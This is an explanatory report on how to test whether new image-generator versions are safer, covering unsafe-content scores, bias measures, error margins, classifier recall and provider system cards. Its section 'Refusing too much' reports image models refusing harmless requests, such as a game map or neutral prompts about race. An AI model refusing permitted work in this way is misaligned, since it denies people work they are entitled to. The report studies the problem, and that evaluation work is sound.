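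XL's safer pictures did not always match the request. Among the prompts that no longer produced unsafe pictures, 29 referred to sex only indirectly, mostly through artists' names, and XL's pictures plausibly fitted all of them. Another 21 used explicit sexual words, and XL's pictures only partly fitted 19 of those. XL seems to have interpreted the indirect prompts better than the old version did. For the explicit prompts, it may simply have lacked the training material to produce what was requested, and someone could supply that material by training the model further.

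Most of the improvement was in sexual content. In the slides for their conference talk, Wu and colleagues say that the other four categories received less attention, and two of the researchers, looking through the images, found similar levels of unsafety in all three versions. A request for a person with a "deformed and broken body" produced similarly horrific images each time, though the drawing improved. *Beyond the Safety Tax* likewise reports that sexual content fell by eight points between versions 1.4 and 2.1, while hate rose by two.

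Newer evidence gives no reason to expect the decline to continue. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year. Hate and self-harm rose fastest, while nudity stayed roughly flat. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding better than it first appears to, since both suggest that developers have concentrated on nudity. But the later study covers many developers, uses a judge with a wider definition of harm and includes far more non-sexual prompts. Friedrich and colleagues also point out that greater realism can raise the measured rate even if developers have not relaxed their precautions.

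Researchers took one of their own generators, which had been trained without any images labelled unsafe, and trained it a little further on about 3,000 attractive pictures, all safe according to four judges. Its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. A provider might well describe such an update as a cosmetic improvement and see no reason to test it.

### Gender and race in the same versions

Bias shows only across many pictures, so it has to be measured differently. Wu and colleagues used each version to generate 50 pictures of each of ten occupations and ten kinds of person, such as "poor person" or "thug". Two classifiers labelled the apparent gender and race of each face, and human annotators settled disagreements. The gender labels are more reliable than the race labels, since the classifiers agreed on gender in 92% of images and on race in 56%.

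The researchers then calculated the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between each group's share of the pictures and an equal share. With N groups, where group i has share xᵢ, the formula is

MAD = (1/N) × Σ |xᵢ − 1/N|

In version 1.5, 55.1% of the pictures for "cook" showed men and 44.9% showed women. Each share is 0.051 from 0.5, so the average distance from equality is 0.051. In XL every cook was a man, so the shares were 1 and 0 and the average distance was 0.5, the maximum for two groups. With six racial groups the maximum is only 0.278, so a reader cannot compare a gender figure directly with a race figure.

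Averaged over the ten occupations, gender skew rose from 0.417 in version 1.5 to 0.456 in version 2.1 and 0.490 in XL, close to the maximum of 0.5. For the ten kinds of person, it fell from 0.391 to 0.357, then rose to 0.411. For "person stealing" in XL, the published table gives 91.9% male and a deviation of 0.237, but 91.9% corresponds to a deviation of 0.419. The published XL average is correct only if the entry is 0.419, so this looks like a copying error that doesn't affect the conclusion. Anyone who reuses the table should recalculate the deviations from the percentages.

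Mean absolute deviation measures how lopsided the pictures are, but not which group they favour, so the score can improve while a stereotype moves from one minority to another. In version 1.5, 89.6% of the faces drawn for "illegal person" appeared Latino or Hispanic. In version 2.1 the largest group was Black, at 62.8%, and in XL it was Asian, at 67.3%. Yet the deviation for this prompt fell from 0.222 to 0.147 between version 1.5 and XL, which looks like an improvement. For "poor person", the largest group was Black in the first two versions, but in XL 70.5% of the faces appeared Asian. Almost none of the faces for either prompt were white in any version. An evaluator should publish the shares for each group next to the score.

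In *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues propose using the normalised Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. It runs from 0 when all groups have equal shares to 1 when only one group appears, however many groups there are, which makes gender and race easier to compare. But when the target is an equal share for every group, this measure also fails to detect two groups swapping shares, because its value stays the same.

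*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) extends the gender results by one version. Gupta and Brown tested 20 occupations with five phrasings each and the same 20 seeds throughout. They measured the distance between the male share and 50%, in percentage points. It rose from 28.9 in version 1.5 to 31.5 in version 2.1 and 32.5 in XL, then fell to 29.1 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. This supports the upward trend that Wu and colleagues found up to XL, but the rise is much smaller, probably in part because half of the occupations are historically female and the models often drew those as a mixture of men and women.

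The improved version, 3 Medium, still got worse in some respects. It showed pilots as male in 98% of images, compared with 80% to 88% in the earlier versions. The newest model was also the most sensitive to wording, so a test with only one phrasing could give a misleading result. With 100 images per occupation, the margin of error was about ten percentage points either way. Wu and colleagues had only 50, so their figure of 55.1% for male cooks is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, but the later rise to 100% is far too large to be chance.

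### How many prompts are enough

For the unsafe score, the list of differences provides the margin of error directly. Call the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences s and the number of prompts n. Miller's 95% margin for the average difference is

margin = 1.96 × s / √n

This example uses 0.3 for s, a plausible value that a tester would replace with the one from the data. With 1,334 prompts, the margin is 1.96 × 0.3 / √1,334, or about 0.016. With 100 prompts, it is about 0.059. Halving the margin requires four times as many prompts.

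Stable Diffusion's unsafe score fell by 0.065 from version 1.5 to 2.1, and by 0.031 from 2.1 to XL. With 1,334 prompts, both drops are well outside the margin of error. With 100 prompts, the first would barely have exceeded the margin and the second would have been indistinguishable from noise. Wu and colleagues also tested a successor, Stable Cascade, which scored 0.117 against XL's 0.113, a difference too small to distinguish from noise even with all 1,334 prompts.

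The test is sensitive because the formula uses the difference between the two versions' scores on each prompt. Some prompts are dangerous for any version and others for none, and subtraction removes that shared variation. If each version's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5, the differences also have a standard deviation of 0.3. A tester who ignored the pairing and compared the two averages would get a margin of 0.023 from the same images. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the paired method for general use because it requires nothing extra.

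Counting images instead of prompts makes the margin of error look smaller than it is. Ten images from one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, and *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, warns that treating them as independent understates the error. Gupta and Brown's comparisons of whole models have this problem, because each treats 2,000 images from only 100 prompts as separate observations.

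The other mistake is to treat similar prompts as independent. Forty prompts that name the same erotic artist amount to far fewer than forty independent tests. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. He recommends grouping related items and calculating the error from the groups. If image prompts were as closely related, the margin of 0.016 would grow to about 0.05.

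The overall score also depends on how the average is weighted. For Stable Cascade, Wu and colleagues published a score for each of the five prompt sources, and the overall figure of 0.117 is the plain average of those five. The 30 template prompts therefore count as much as the 500 from 4chan. Weighting every prompt equally would give 0.103. If they calculated the scores for the three earlier versions in the same way, the margin under the same assumption is about 0.026, because the 30 template prompts carry a fifth of the weight. The fall of 0.031 from version 2.1 to XL would then be only slightly larger than the margin.

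### When nothing fails

For the worst harms, an evaluator hopes to see no failures, but the formula above doesn't work in that case because a string of zeros has no spread. The evaluator can instead calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of approximately 3/n.

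If a test of n images finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence, so 300 clean images show only that the rate is probably below 1%. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment is harmless.

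| Independent tests | Margin for a difference in unsafe score, if s = 0.3 | Upper bound if nothing fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.059 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.029 | 0.75% |
| 1,334 | 0.016 | 0.22% |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.03% |

Ten clean images from each of 100 prompts are not 1,000 independent tests, so the cautious choice is n = 100. The bound also weakens when the classifier misses violations, rising from 3/n to 3.75/n if it catches only 80% of violating images.

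### Deciding whether to release

If a small test finds "no significant difference" between the two versions, that is almost no evidence that the update is safe to release. Even if 100 prompts show an average change of exactly zero, the true score could still have risen by nearly 0.06, almost as much as Stable Diffusion's score rose between versions 1.5 and 2.1.

Before the test, the provider should decide how large a rise it would tolerate, and release the update only if the whole margin of error lies below that limit. Suppose the limit is 0.02 and the test has 1,334 prompts. If the measured rise is 0.002, the true rise could be as much as 0.018, so the update passes. If the measured rise is 0.01, the true rise could be as much as 0.026, so the provider needs more prompts or a better model. With 100 prompts, the update would pass only if the measured score fell by about 0.04. This rule makes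 a weak test the provider's problem, and the provider can afford to run a bigger one. By Miller's sample-size formula, the provider needs about 1,770 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 0.02.

The provider should apply the limit to each type of harm separately, because a large improvement on nudity can hide a regression on self-harm. Testing many categories will produce some false alarms, on average one for every twenty unchanged categories at the usual 5% level. Statistical corrections, two of which are included in the *evalci* library, reduce these false alarms but also make real regressions harder to spot. For a safety test, it seems better to treat each alarm as a reason to run new prompts in that category.

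If a provider has promised to prevent a harm altogether, such as undressing a photograph of a real person, it should judge the test results by the 3/n bound rather than by averages. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the provider needs about 3,000 independent attempts in which none succeeds. Even that may not be enough for a very large service. At OpenAI's volume of 4 billion images a week, if one request in 100,000 were such an attempt, there would be 40,000 attempts a week, and a success rate of one in 1,000 would produce 40 fake nudes a week.

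If a test attempt succeeds, engineers will probably block the wording that worked. The count then has to restart from zero with new prompts, because the old ones would mostly test the patch.

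## Why a better score may not mean a safer model

A new version can get a lower unsafe score without being any safer, even when the tester follows every step of a paired comparison. More prompts shrink the margin of error, but they don't help if the test counts unreadable pictures as safe, or if none of the prompts test for the harm that got worse.

### Broken pictures that count as safe

A safety classifier checks an image for objectionable content, so if the generator fails to follow an unsafe request and produces coloured noise, the image counts as safe. Leng and colleagues noticed this when they compared diffusion and multimodal models. The two Stable Diffusion 3.5 models often responded to unsafe requests with complicated wording by producing garbled pixels or an image of the prompt's text.

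The researchers then checked whether the unsafe words were causing the damage. They took 50 unsafe prompts and wrote a harmless version of each by replacing the offensive words. Each model made ten images per prompt, 7,000 in all. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged images for 80% of the unsafe requests and 75.5% of the harmless ones. None of the multimodal models exceeded 5.5% on either set. If Stable Diffusion had been suppressing unsafe material, it should have produced far fewer damaged images for the harmless prompts, so most of the damage must come from poor comprehension. The classifier labelled 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe.

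A tester can correct for this by dividing the unsafe score by the share of intact images. On 500 prompts from 4chan, one of the study's classifiers gave the distilled Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo a score of 0.076 and the multimodal model Bagel 0.106, so Turbo looks safer. But Turbo damaged 66% of its images on the 50 unsafe prompts taken from that set. If it damaged the same share across all 500, and the classifier counted every damaged image as safe, about 22% of Turbo's intact images were unsafe (0.076 / 0.34), compared with 11% of Bagel's. The 50 prompts may have been harder than the rest, which would make 22% too high, but Turbo's corrected score would still be worse than Bagel's unless Turbo damaged fewer than about a third of its images.

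The uncorrected score fairly describes what people can get from the model today, since a garbled picture harms nobody. However, the protection that comes from misunderstanding prompts is accidental, and the next improvement in comprehension will remove it. Both Stable Diffusion models scored zero on the Chinese prompts, which neither could understand, although Large had scored 0.280 on the English originals. A provider that improved the model's Chinese would probably raise its score on those prompts without weakening any safeguard.

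Damage can also raise the score. Friedrich and colleagues saved copies of their generator at several points during training. The earliest copies produced pure noise, which the judge never flagged as unsafe. A slightly later copy produced recognisable but crude pictures, and the judge flagged 33.5% of them, compared with 15.6% of those from the fully trained model.

A low unsafe score doesn't show that a model is safer if the model also fails on harmless requests of the same difficulty. Testers should therefore pair each unsafe request with a comparable harmless one, have people count the damaged images from both versions of the model, and test in every language the product supports.

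### Old prompts, new abilities

Testers reuse prompt collections because a fixed set makes versions comparable, but the collections become outdated. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled 6,432 new prompts and compared them with five older collections, using the same classifiers and only the kinds of harm that all six collections covered. Stable Diffusion 3 looked slightly safer than version 1.4 on every older collection but riskier on the new prompts, with 78.5% of its images classified as unsafe, against 69.0% for version 1.4. A tester's choice of prompts would therefore have determined whether the newer model appeared safer.

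The likely reason is that the researchers' prompts are clearer. Many of the older prompts are vague or garbled, while the researchers had a language model rewrite theirs in plain, specific English, which a capable generator can follow more closely.

This result is open to a serious objection, because the researchers kept a prompt only if it had produced the intended content in trials on Stable Diffusion 3 and another model, FLUX. That selection favoured prompts on which Stable Diffusion 3 would do badly. But CogView4, which was not used to select prompts, also looked safer than Stable Diffusion 1.4 on all five older collections and riskier on the new one. The reversal is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain because prompts that produce the intended content on one recent model are likely to do so on others.

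Zhang and colleagues also ran a broader test with 14 categories, in which a prompt counted as a failure if either of two images was risky. Stable Diffusion 3 did better than version 1.4 on both categories of pornography and worse on the other 12. The failure rate fell from 97.6% to 83.4% for explicit pornography, but rose from 52.6% to 91.6% for illegal trade. A tester who used only pornography prompts would have reported a clear improvement.

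The remedy is to keep the old set of test prompts so that scores can be compared across versions, add a new set at each major update, and report the results for the two sets separately. Whoever writes the new prompts should not choose them based on the images that the old or new version of the model produces.

### Images that are harmful because they are useful

Newer generators can draw legible text and orderly layouts, which creates harms that few older test prompts cover. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests requests for images that help someone deceive people or do something dangerous, such as forged records, fake app screens and diagrams of hazardous procedures. In one example, a laboratory certificate lists a water sample as passing even though the measurements on it exceed the limits. The image contains no nudity or blood, but it is dangerous because of how someone might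 use it.

Language models drafted 750 such requests, and a request stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of five human reviewers approved it. The researchers gave the remaining 669 to 11 generators, which refused 2.45% of them on average. Three AI judges then rated each image from 1 to 5 for how fully it realised the requested harm. In the table, an image is strongly harmful if its average rating was above 4. Nano Banana is Google's family of image generators.

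| Generator | Requests refused | Images rated strongly harmful | Strongly harmful images per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 3.59% | 91.69% | 88 |
| GPT Image 2 | 5.38% | 94.62% | 90 |
| Nano Banana | 2.69% | 24.81% | 24 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 2.99% | 62.48% | 61 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.54% | 85.56% | 83 |

OpenAI could truthfully have announced that GPT Image 2 refused 1.5 times as many of these requests as GPT Image 1.5. But when a request got through, GPT Image 2 was more likely to produce what the user wanted. For GPT Image 1.5, 96.41% of requests got through and 91.69% of the resulting images were strongly harmful, so 88.4% of all requests produced a strongly harmful image. The same calculation gives 89.5% for GPT Image 2.

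A difference of one percentage point is too small to call a regression, since the margin of error with 669 prompts is around three points, though comparing results prompt by prompt could narrow it. The extra refusals therefore brought no measurable improvement. Zhu and colleagues describe the published percentages as shares of the assessed images, but they may be shares of all requests, because GPT Image 2's figure is exactly 100% minus its refusal rate. In that case, no multiplication is needed, and the rise is from about 92% to 95%.

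Strongly harmful images rose from about 24 per 100 requests with Nano Banana to 61 with Nano Banana 2, an increase far too large to be chance, while refusals barely changed. The older model followed prompts less closely, scoring 4.01 out of 5 for consistency with the prompt, compared with 4.33 for the newer one. It probably seemed safer because its forgeries were poor. The cut-off of 4 for strongly harmful images exaggerates the increase, since the average harm rating rose only from 3.93 to 4.59 and many images probably passed the cut-off by a small amount.

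These ratings measure what is visible in a picture, and nobody tested whether the forgeries would fool a bank. The AI judges agreed well with people on 300 images, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94. An evaluator should be suspicious when a provider publishes a higher refusal rate for a model that also produces much better images, and should ask for the number of harmful images per request.

### Capability and training data

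On both benchmarks, more capable generators tended to be riskier. Across the 11 models that Zhu and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between following the prompt and realising the harm was 0.96. This figure is less informative than it looks, because every request was for something harmful, which makes following the request nearly the same as realising the harm, and because the same judges scored both. Still, it suggests that the models' safeguards rarely prevented the harm when a model could follow the prompt.

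Controlled training experiments give better evidence on causes. Friedrich and colleagues tripled the size of their generator while keeping the same training data, and the unsafe rate hardly changed (16.6% for the small model and 16.3% for the large one). The content of the training data mattered more than size.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
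| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The proportion of unsafe images in the training data seems to affect a model's output more than their number does. The same 96,000 unsafe images made up 1.2% of a collection of 7.9 million images and 9.6% of a collection of one million. The model trained on the larger collection produced unsafe images 20.6% of the time, and the model trained on the smaller one did so 26.2% of the time.

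In the first row of the table, a model trained on data with no flagged images still produced unsafe pictures for about one request in six on the mostly adversarial test. A provider's claim that it removed all unsafe images from its training data therefore does not mean that the model cannot draw them. The researchers also tried a stricter filter that discarded every image flagged by any of four classifiers, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. When they trained on filtered real photographs instead of synthetic pictures, it rose to 23.1%. They suspect that the model combines things it learned from separate, harmless images.

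Replacing the text encoder with one trained to disregard unsafe concepts lowered the rate more, to 9.6%. Filtering still seems worth doing, since it did not measurably reduce image quality. But filtering is a step in making the model, and the provider still has to test the weights it releases, particularly if it fine-tuned them after filtering the data.

### When the judge makes the difference

Using the same judge for both versions cancels out most of its errors only if it is equally accurate on both, which is doubtful when the pictures look different. Leng and colleagues compared three classifiers with human labels on 400 images. OpenAI's moderation tool matched the human labels on 89.2% of them, a research classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and Stable Diffusion's own safety checker on 59.0%. Wu and colleagues had found about 80% agreement for the Stable Diffusion checker on images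 from older models. The two samples also differ in other ways, but a checker designed for early Stable Diffusion may well be less accurate on images from later versions.

Suppose that a share p of a version's images is truly unsafe. The judge has recall r, and it wrongly flags a share f of the safe images. The tester will measure

measured share = p × r + (1 − p) × f

Suppose that 20% of the images are unsafe in both versions and the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe images. If its recall is 90% on the old version, the measured share is 19.6%. If its recall falls to 60% on the new version, the measured share is 13.6%. The update appears to have cut unsafe images by almost a third, although nothing has changed. A tester who knows r and f for each version can recover the true share:

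p = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

For the new version this gives (0.136 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or 20%. To estimate r and f, people need to label a sample of images from each version, including some that the judge passed.

There is more evidence that changing the judge alters the scores more than the ranking. In *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for multimodal generators, three AI judges and a panel of people all ranked the models in the same order, though single judges sometimes disagreed about which tasks were riskiest. The ranking was a little less consistent in the results from Leng and colleagues. Both diffusion models scored below all five multimodal models on every prompt set with their preferred classifier, but with Unsafe Diffusion as the judge, the multimodal model Janus scored below Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on two of the five sets (0.390 against 0.410, and 0.313 against 0.383).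 Those sets have only 30 prompts each, so this could be noise, but it is a reason to check a close ranking with a second judge.

A judge may also miss most of the harmful images in one category. Zhang and colleagues tested one common detector that recognised 97.8% of explicitly pornographic images but only 2.2% of bloody ones. Another recognised 10.5% of the pornographic images and 88.5% of the bloody ones. The gaps are wider for functional harms such as forged records. Zhu and colleagues tested five dedicated safety classifiers on 500 images that people had confirmed as harmful. When given only the image, the classifiers had recall ranging from 1.6% to 44%. LlavaGuard, the main judge in the study by Friedrich and colleagues, had the lowest recall. It may be adequate for nudity and violence, but a tester who relied on it would be unlikely to notice if a new version of an image generator became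 much better at forging certificates.

A near-zero score in a category therefore means little until somebody has tested the judge on known examples from that category. Giving the judge the prompt as well as the picture can help. Doing so raised the recall of one classifier, Llama Guard 4, from 14.6% to 43.0%. Zhu and colleagues also built a method that separately assesses the image's content, the harm it supports and how the layout contributes. It reached 90.8% recall with no false alarms on 200 harmless images. They tested it on the same categories they had designed it for, so other researchers may get lower figures.

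### Refusing too much

If a safety test contains only harmful prompts, a generator that refuses every request would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless. Such a test rewards over-blocking, which means refusing permitted requests.

For *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote thousands of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as one for a fireworks tutorial set in the video game Minecraft. They tested four generators, now rather old, on 1,800 of these and 1,785 harmful requests. The systems that handled harmful requests more safely also refused more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 across models and categories. Refusal rates also depended heavily on the safeguards around a model. In the category of individual privacy, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused 88% of harmless requests in ChatGPT but only 7.5% through the programming interface. Ordinary users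 would have seen far fewer refusals, because the researchers deliberately kept prompts that another model tended to refuse.

Current models still block some harmless requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. According to *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes, Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, and for 44.0% of those about race. Some of the failed prompts were neutral, including one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. Yet in the test by Zhu and colleagues, the same model refused only 3% of requests for forgeries and other harmful artefacts. The two teams may have used different settings, but the contrast suggests that the model's safeguards react more to sensitive topics than to harmful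 purposes.

Refusals can also distort the scores for the images that remain. Suppose an old version answers ten prompts and draws a stereotype for five of them, a rate of 50%. The new version refuses four of those five and draws a stereotype for one of the remaining six prompts, a rate of 17%. The old version also drew one stereotype on those six prompts, so the lower rate comes entirely from the refusals. *IMPLICIT-Bench* warns that its average for Nano Banana 2 covers a different mix of prompts from the averages for other models. A tester should therefore compare the versions on the prompts that both answered.

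Even counting refusals takes some care. Most of the services covered by *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) return a specific error code when they block content. Nano Banana returned no such code, so the researchers counted its "unknown" errors as refusals after checking some by hand. With a service like that, a technical fault could be counted as a refusal. Testers should save the original error messages and repeat failed requests later, especially since *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* found that some refusals disappeared on a second attempt.

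Even with reliable counts, someone has to decide how many wrong refusals are acceptable. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are harmful, and a stricter filter blocks 95% of them instead of 90% but wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests instead of 1%. For every million requests, it blocks 50 more harmful ones and almost 10,000 more harmless ones. Most people would accept that trade-off to prevent sexual images of children, but few would accept it to protect a company's logo, so a provider should set the limit separately for each kind of harm.

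## What providers test and publish at each release

Outsiders cannot switch off a hosted model's filters or rerun a version the provider has withdrawn, so they often depend on the provider's own account of an update. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April 2026, is a useful example because it gives raw counts as well as percentages.

### The counts for ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI wrote prompts designed to provoke violations of its content rules and generated 3,112 images from them in the product's standard (or "instant") mode. An automated grader judged ten times whether each image broke the rules, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI then checked which violating images its safeguards would have caught, either from the request (the prompt layer) or from the picture (the image layer). It did the same for the thinking mode.

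The card has a total for each layer. Subtracting one total from another shows how much the layers overlap.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged violating | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image layer only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt layer only | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
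| Recall (caught / violating) | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Share of all images that got through | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Judging by recall alone, the thinking mode looks clearly less safe. But the share of images that get through also depends on how many violating images the model produces in the first place:

share getting through = share violating × (1 − recall)

The thinking mode produced violating images about a third as often as the standard mode (6.7% against 22.0%), but the safeguards missed about three times as large a share of them (12.5% against 3.9%). Multiplying the two rates for each mode gives the overall rate at which violating images were produced and missed, which is just under 0.9% in both.

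The thinking mode's training explains why there were fewer violating images, but OpenAI does not explain why recall fell. It probably fell because the remaining images were harder to catch. For example, suppose a filter catches every blatant violation and half of the subtle ones. If a model produces 180 blatant violations and 20 subtle ones from 1,000 prompts, the filter catches 190 of 200, a recall of 95%. If a safer model produces only 40 blatant violations and 20 subtle ones from the same prompts, the filter catches 50 of 60. Its recall drops to 83%, although ten images get through in both cases.

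The prompt layer's results fit this explanation. It caught 77.2% of violating images in the standard mode but only 47.8% in the thinking mode, so the requests behind the thinking mode's violating images probably looked more innocent. Another possibility is that the thinking mode added something objectionable that was not in the request, perhaps from a web search. If the first explanation is right, the thinking mode's training mostly prevented images that the filters would have stopped anyway, though it would still help if a filter failed.

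The thinking mode's recall is also less certain than it would be if the 464 images had all come from different prompts. OpenAI got so few violating images on the first run that it ran the same prompts again, so several of the 58 misses may come from one prompt. Some prompts probably also counted more than others, since 6,944 is not a multiple of 3,112.

OpenAI's headline "safe output" rates of 99.1% and 99.2% count every image that either followed the rules or would have been caught. With no safeguards, the two modes would have scored 78.0% and 93.3%, so 99% is not the filters' success rate. The score also depends on how well the grader recognises violations. If it recognised only 90% of them, it wrongly passed about 76 images in the standard mode as safe. Between 27 and 103 violating images, or up to 3.3%, could then have got through, depending on how many of those 76 the filters caught.

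OpenAI warns that none of these rates applies to ordinary traffic. Hardly anyone writes prompts like those in the tests. At September's volume of 3 billion images a week, a rate of 0.87% would let through about 26 million violating images weekly if every request resembled the test prompts, about 26,000 if one in 1,000 did, and about 260 if one in 100,000 did. OpenAI does not publish the actual proportion.

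Repeated attempts would also raise these rates. If each attempt at a prompt were independent, five attempts would raise the chance of getting at least one violating image from 0.9% to 4.3%.

### From a biology test to a new safeguard

OpenAI (2025) decided that GPT-4o's image generator needed no new tests for severe risks beyond those it had already run on GPT-4o itself. For version 2.0, it ran a new test for such risks, asking the model for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make biotoxins. A few of the pictures worried its bioweapons expert.

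OpenAI responded by treating the model as if it had "High" capability in biology, the level at which its internal rules call for stronger safeguards. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and had its safety reasoning model apply the policy to every uploaded and generated picture. It also began reviewing users' conversations for repeated misuse, and it suspends some of the accounts involved. This is the clearest case in OpenAI's image cards of a test leading to a specific safeguard.

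The evidence that the safeguard works is weaker. OpenAI tested it on 772 images "that fell into this risk category" and reported recall and precision "comparable" to those of its text filters, but gave neither figure. Precision depends on false alarms, which only harmless images can cause, so OpenAI must have tested some of those too. The card does not include their number.

For version 2.5, OpenAI changed the test. It gave the generator biology and cybersecurity questions written for language models, prompted it to draw its reasoning and answer as a picture, and graded the answer. Neither variant reached the "High" level, but OpenAI kept the safeguards. Answering exam questions is a different task from producing a useful diagram, so the result does not show that version 2.5 draws fewer dangerous infographics than version 2.0.

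### Was the next version safer?

The card for version 2.5 improves on its predecessor by comparing the versions directly. OpenAI gave the same prompts to version 2.0 and to the two variants of 2.5, Flare and Sunburst. Violating images got through for 1.64% of prompts with version 2.0, 1.41% with Flare and 1.09% with Sunburst.

Sunburst did better than version 2.0 on the same test, even though the reported figure rose from 0.87% in the April card to 1.09% in the September card. Version 2.0's figure almost doubled between the two cards, so OpenAI must have changed something about the measurement. A reader who compared the cards without noticing this baseline would wrongly conclude that the update had made things worse.

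The September card doesn't give prompt counts, but they can be estimated from its percentages because the number of failures must be whole. The percentages fit 51 failures for version 2.0, 44 for Flare and 34 for Sunburst out of about 3,112 prompts, the same number as in April. OpenAI therefore probably reused its prompts. If so, version 2.0 went from 27 failures to 51 on the same set, a larger increase than chance would normally produce. A stricter grader, different filter settings or a new definition of failure could explain it.

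None of the differences in failure rate was statistically significant. Based on the reconstructed counts, the margin of error is at most about 0.6 percentage points. Sunburst's true failure rate could be from 1.1 points lower than version 2.0's to about the same, while Flare's could be up to 0.4 points higher than version 2.0's. A provider that would tolerate a rise of 0.1 points could release Sunburst with some confidence, but would need a larger test for Flare.

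OpenAI's significance test uses only the prompts on which two versions had different outcomes. If the counts of 34 failures for Sunburst and 51 for version 2.0 are right, the two versions can have failed on no more than about nine of the same prompts, because a larger overlap would have made the improvement significant. At least about 25 of Sunburst's failures must then have been on prompts that version 2.0 handled safely. Retesting only version 2.0's known failures would have missed these.

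OpenAI also breaks the September results down by policy. For sexual content, Sunburst's safeguards blocked 89.1% of the prompts, and 10.4% led to a safe picture. For hateful content, the safeguards blocked 11.9%, and 87.7% led to a safe picture. Protection against sexual images therefore depends almost entirely on blocking, so an unannounced change to a filter would do the most harm there.

Some of these categories are very small. The drop in extremist images from 2.56% to zero is consistent with a test of 39 prompts, which would make it a difference of one image. Both variants did slightly worse than version 2.0 on requests about wrongdoing, at 3.27% for Flare and 2.86% for Sunburst, against 2.45%. OpenAI says its "minor regressions are not statistically significant". But the percentages are consistent with a test of 245 prompts, and a test of that size could miss a rise of almost four percentage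 points for Flare.

Across its cards, OpenAI has gained some tests and lost others.

| | March 2025 | Version 2.0, April 2026 | Version 2.5, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the prompts | Outside testers | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Outcomes counted as safe | 97.1% | 99.1% standard, 99.2% thinking | 98.9% Sunburst, 98.6% Flare |
| Comparison with an earlier version | Bias only | None | Yes, on the same prompts |
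| Recall of each layer | Not for this test | Yes | No |
| Refusals of permitted requests | Yes | No | No |
| Gender and race in pictures | Yes | No | No |

The figures in the second row do not show a trend, because the prompts and definitions changed. The two later cards also omit figures for wrong refusals, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI got its results partly by refusing more legitimate requests, as it did in 2025.

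In the system card for version 2.0, OpenAI links to a product announcement for version 1.5. A search found no separate system card for 1.5, so readers cannot tell whether 2.0 was safer. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page does list a card for version 2.6, with sections on evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI's announcement of version 2.5 included a section on safety, but its announcement of 2.6, two months later, gives safety less space and has no such heading.

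### Google measures quality and describes safety

Google's model cards use the technical names of the Nano Banana generators, so the card for Nano Banana 2 is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026). Its careful comparison between versions covers only quality. People chose between pairs of pictures, and Google converted their choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. For overall preference, Nano Banana 2 scored 1,073 and the original Nano Banana 942, each with a margin of error of about six points. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Nano Banana 2 would win about 68% of direct comparisons.

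Google DeepMind also tested for regressions using popular requests from earlier versions, which are unlikely to include deliberate attempts to forge documents. The rating for factual infographics rose from 881 to 1,074, but the same ability can help a forger, and Zhu and colleagues got strongly harmful pictures far more often from the newer model.

The safety section of Google's card lists automated and human tests, attacks by specialist teams and checks by evaluators outside the development team, but gives no results. The card's "known limitations" include blurry small text and confusion between left and right, but no safety failures. For severe risks, Google relies on tests of a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and argues that the image model is unlikely to be more dangerous. That is reasonable for knowledge the two models share, but it may miss problems in the images themselves, such as the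 biology problem OpenAI found by having an expert look at pictures.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), the card for a cheaper model released in June, follows the same pattern. Both cards refer readers to the underlying language model's card for more on safety. For Nano Banana 2, that is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which reports changes in safety scores since the previous version and marks regressions in red. These scores cover written replies, including replies to pictures, but not the pictures a model generates.

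Google DeepMind wrote in its *Imagen 4 Model Card* that the model performed "similar to or better than" Imagen 3 on Google's safety tests, so Google can evidently compare the safety of successive image models. But it gave no numbers, so an outsider cannot tell which tests showed an improvement.

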